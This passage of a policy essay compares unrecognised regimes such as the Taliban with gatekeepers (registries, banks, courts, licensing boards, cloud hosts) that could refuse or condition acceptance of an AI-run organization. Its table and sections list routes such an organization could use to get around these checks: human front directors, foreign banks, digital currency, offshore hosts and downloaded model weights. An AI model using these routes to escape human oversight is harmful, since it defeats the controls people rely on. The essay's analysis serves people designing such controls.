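For these regimes, support from one powerful state outweighed dozens of refusals. Japan garrisoned Manchukuo, and Turkey still pays many of Northern Cyprus's bills. Rhodesia became much weaker when its backers changed their policies. Portugal gave up Mozambique in 1975, which opened a long border to guerrillas, and South Africa pressed Smith the following year to accept majority rule. Iraq had no outside backer for its annexation of Kuwait, but reversing it still took military force.

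Among companies, a backer could be a single bank or computer host willing to deal when the others are not. If any of ten banks could serve the port, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the port would probably find an account. If only one bank could serve it, the chance of refusal would be 90%. Refusal therefore works best at a choke point, where one or a few gatekeepers can withhold the acceptance an organization needs.

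Exporters could not get around the European Court of Justice's ruling on northern Cypriot fruit and potatoes by turning to a friendly official in Ankara, because no official there could supply the certificates that Britain required. A seller of diesel or office paper has no such leverage, because a buyer it refuses can go to another seller.

### What Washington still holds over the Taliban

Zelin of The Washington Institute argued in August 2026 that the United States still had four levers over the Taliban.

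**The UN seat.** Each year a committee of the General Assembly advises on whose delegates may represent each country. The United States has quietly kept the Taliban's delegates out. Zelin calls this the last barrier the Taliban have not passed, but warns that they could get through if Russia pressed their case and enough of the committee's rotating members agreed. He wants Washington to publish its conditions for dropping its opposition, which would include reopening girls' secondary schools and universities, letting women work for the UN and charities, and extraditing foreign fighters.

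American sanctions make many dealings with Afghanistan illegal without a Treasury licence. Zelin suggests narrow licences that expire unless the Taliban meet a condition. For instance, banks might regain some links to the international payment system once inspectors confirm that schools are open.

Central Asian governments would prefer not to depend only on Chinese and Russian finance for railways and power lines through Afghanistan. American lenders could offer an alternative on condition that the projects employ women.

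The talks in Qatar have helped free detained Americans but produced nothing lasting on other subjects. Zelin thinks they need a permanent envoy and an agreed agenda so that each delegation does not start over.

The levers matter because the Taliban lack capital. About half of Afghanistan's 45 million people need humanitarian aid, and billions of dollars of central bank reserves remain frozen. But the levers are only proposals, and the record so far is discouraging. The Taliban refused American requests for Bagram air base and for abandoned weapons. The United Arab Emirates signed a $10 billion investment memorandum and Kazakhstan promised $500 million for a railway, both without political conditions. The Washington Institute concludes that the Taliban now give up less for each recognition than for the one before.

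Zelin contrasts this with Syria, whose new government also has jihadist origins. That government had at least 4,000 diplomatic engagements in about twenty months, more than the Taliban had in five years. Washington coordinated a planned sequence of relief with Turkey, the Gulf states and Europe. But Zelin also says Syria's leaders had begun to change years earlier, when they governed only one province. Conditions may therefore have rewarded a change already under way, and they might have less effect on rulers who do not want to change.

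Just Security's *A System Working* presents the empty UN seat as a success, won largely by Afghan civil society and women's groups, who have denied the Taliban the legal recognition it most wanted. But it also finds that the Taliban's human rights record has worsened. These findings are compatible because refusing the seat protects the meaning of the seat, whether or not it helps people in Afghanistan.

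### The gatekeepers an AI-run organization would meet

An AI-run company needs permission or cooperation from more places than a regime with its own army does. The last column of the table is an inference from how people already avoid similar checks.

| Gatekeeper | Who decides | What they can withhold | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registry | A state or national official | Legal personality | Register elsewhere, or use an ordinary company with a human owner |
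| Bank | Its compliance staff, under government rules | An account and payments | A human signatory, a foreign bank or digital currency |
| Court | A judge, once somebody sues | Enforcement of contracts and debts | Human directors who bring the claim, or arbitration abroad |
| Licensing board | The board, under rules made by legislators | Permission to do reserved work | A licensed person who signs for the AI |
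| Public buyer | A ministry, city or agency | Contracts and concessions | A human-run bidder that subcontracts the work |
| Cloud or chip supplier | The supplier, sometimes on government orders | Computing power | A host abroad, or a downloaded model on the company's own machines |

#### Registries and ownership disclosure

American registries ask little about who controls a company, and the federal government no longer asks most companies. A 2021 law required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN. The Treasury suspended this requirement for American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only about 20,000 foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently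 Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense" that spared law-abiding small businesses without compromising national security. FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported. Foreign companies no longer have to name their American owners, so an American who fronted for a foreign AI-run company would not appear in the database either.

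The old rule alone would not have exposed an AI-controlled company. Its owners would have truthfully reported their own names, and the form did not require them to say whether they still made the decisions. But the rule would have given investigators a person to question, and would have shown whether the same person was listed for 400 companies.

#### Banks and digital currency

Banks now do more of this work. When a company opens an account, they must still identify the people behind it, including one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN considers this requirement an important control but is legally required to revise the rule, so the requirement may change.

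A nominal human head satisfies the rule. The harbour master at the port has a passport, a title and a genuine signature. A bank that wanted to know more would have to ask for evidence of what the directors had decided, such as the last ten payments they stopped and their reasons.

Digital currency offers a partial way around the banks. Nobody can close a Bitcoin account, because no company runs the network, and software can hold the password. But most business in digital currency uses tokens tied to the dollar, and the firms that issue them can freeze them. A 2025 US law requires American issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. The port's dockers also need ordinary money to pay their rent, so at some point the funds have to go through an exchange or a bank that checks identities. An organization that only bought computing power and sold software might never need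 to convert its funds into ordinary money.

#### Courts

A judge can refuse to enforce a contract, or can appoint a receiver to replace a company's managers, but only if someone brings a case. The port's suppliers have no reason to sue while the port pays them. If the port itself needs to go to court, its directors can authorize the claim, and the AI systems need not appear in it.

Companies can also agree in their contracts to have a private tribunal settle disputes through arbitration. Under a 1958 treaty, courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. They may refuse if an award would violate public policy, but AI management alone probably would not be grounds for refusal.

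#### Professional licences

Legislators can reserve some work for people. A 2026 Delaware law, for example, bars non-human nurses and physicians, even though the state is considering a new kind of company for AI managers. A port also needs licensed people, including the pilots who guide ships into harbour.

A licence holder can lose their livelihood by misusing the licence, which is more than most company directors risk. A pilot therefore has a reason to disobey the port's AI systems if an order looks dangerous. Licensing gives less protection when the licence holder sees only the finished paperwork. A doctor who signs 300 AI diagnoses a day is still licensed, and the licensing board will probably learn of the problem only after a patient complains.

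#### Public contracts

The host state has the most power to refuse recognition in the example, because the port could not operate without the state's contract and no other buyer or country can grant the right to run those quays. The state could require the directors to show each year that they can still change the berthing schedule, and replace the company if they can't. An AI-run business that sells to many private customers would not depend on any one of them in this way.

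A public buyer can also use its power for other ends. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 that September, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was over what a human-run company would let its customer do. A buyer could therefore use such a designation to punish a company for keeping a safeguard as well as for lacking one.

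#### Cloud and chip suppliers

A host can stop an AI system quickly, but governments have had limited legal power to order a host to do so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the export of some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and capped how many advanced chips many countries could buy, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

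Refusing to supply chips works slowly, because a port that already owns its computers can run them for years. A company can also download a model whose developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of such models once they publish them. He thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right choke points.

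### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has shown once how fast it can stop a hosted AI system. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

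The government feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details, that the flaw appeared to be narrow, and that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. Anthropic complied despite these objections. It later said the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

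In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. Fable was available again to general users from 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved organizations. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

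The order worked quickly because one company hosted both models and its managers obeyed. It would not have affected a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers. Although the order was about foreigners, it cut off Americans too. If the port's systems had run on Fable 5 with no substitute, ships would have been waiting by nightfall. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who had prepared could have switched to one of them.

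The legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but the rules do not treat the finished form of an ordinary program as a release to foreigners, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, while its order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. A customer sued on 23 June.

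Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing arrived anyway, because other developers had seen what could happen to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

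Secrecy makes a choke point easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute hostile to the administration, gives the example of a president who approves a model from a company his family has invested in and blocks its competitor. It accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* similarly criticizes the administration for governing by broad executive discretion. These objections also apply to AI-run organizations, because a government that can shut them down can use that power to favour the ones that please it.

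### What refusal costs

Refusing to recognize an organization can hurt the people who depend on it more than it hurts the organization. Manchukuo's authorities confiscated property from Polish residents of Harbin and told one wealthy owner that Poland did not appreciate Manchukuo's importance. Afghanistan's economy shrank by 27% in the first few years after the Taliban returned, according to Responsible Statecraft, which attributes the decline to both the Taliban's policies and American sanctions.

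Most of the Afghan harm came from sanctions, frozen reserves and the sudden loss of aid, and a government can decline to recognize a regime without imposing any of these. A bank could likewise reject new orders from the port's AI systems but keep paying wages under a court's supervision. It would need to arrange this beforehand, since dockers cannot wait several months for a judge to approve their wages.

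Refusal can also reduce the refuser's influence. Western governments cut their contacts with Kabul after the Taliban restricted girls' education and women's work. The Washington Institute found that Western officials then had almost no regular access to the Afghans who made policy, and that women nearly disappeared from the published record of the Taliban's meetings. The Wilson Center's *The Case for a Middle Course in Afghanistan* recommends dealing selectively with the Taliban to find out who can deliver what, without recognizing them. A bank that closes the port's account likewise can no longer see the port's payments and has no one to ask about them.

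### Acceptance that can be withdrawn

The alternative is to accept an organization conditionally and for a limited time. Zelin argues for temporary Treasury licences because they leave Washington "something to withdraw", which lifting the sanctions outright would not. Anthropic's return to the market was partly conditional in practice, since it came with promises of early testing and the government kept the power to act again. Delaware's proposed trial of AI-run companies would work similarly.

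Conditions only work if the threat to withdraw is believable. Suppose the port's bank requires it to employ eight planners who can run the berths by hand, at a cost of £400,000 a year, and losing the account would cost the port £2 million. Complying saves the port money if it thinks the bank is more than 20% likely to close the account over a breach. It probably does think so in the first year. After ten years, the whole town relies on the port and everyone knows the bank would be very reluctant to close the account, so the port might put the chance at 10%. The expected loss is then only £200,000, so the port would save money by dismissing the planners.

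A smaller penalty that the bank would be willing to impose works better. If the bank charged £500,000 for a breach and always collected it, keeping the planners would still be cheaper than breaching. The bank could also restrict the account in steps, such as by requiring a director to explain each payment above £50,000. Access to AI systems can also be partial, as when the US government returned Mythos to about 100 organizations before it made Fable generally available.

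Someone also has to check that the port meets the conditions. The Washington Institute warns that Western governments now rely too heavily on the Taliban's own accounts of their meetings, and that nobody can enforce conditions without independent information. The bank would need to see a drill at the port with the berthing system switched off, because the directors might sincerely believe the planners could cope without it and be wrong.

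Unlike outright refusal, conditional acceptance lets the organization keep paying wages and lets outsiders see what it is doing. It also gives the organization more time to become indispensable, so it is a poor choice where nobody is prepared to withdraw acceptance. Refusal is better for an organization that few people depend on and that cannot meet the conditions, such as a new company that will not name anyone who can switch off its AI. Either approach can fail if a rival offers better terms. A second bank that opened an account for the port without asking questions would give it a way around the first bank's refusal or conditions, as Kazakhstan's railway money did for the Taliban with other countries' terms.
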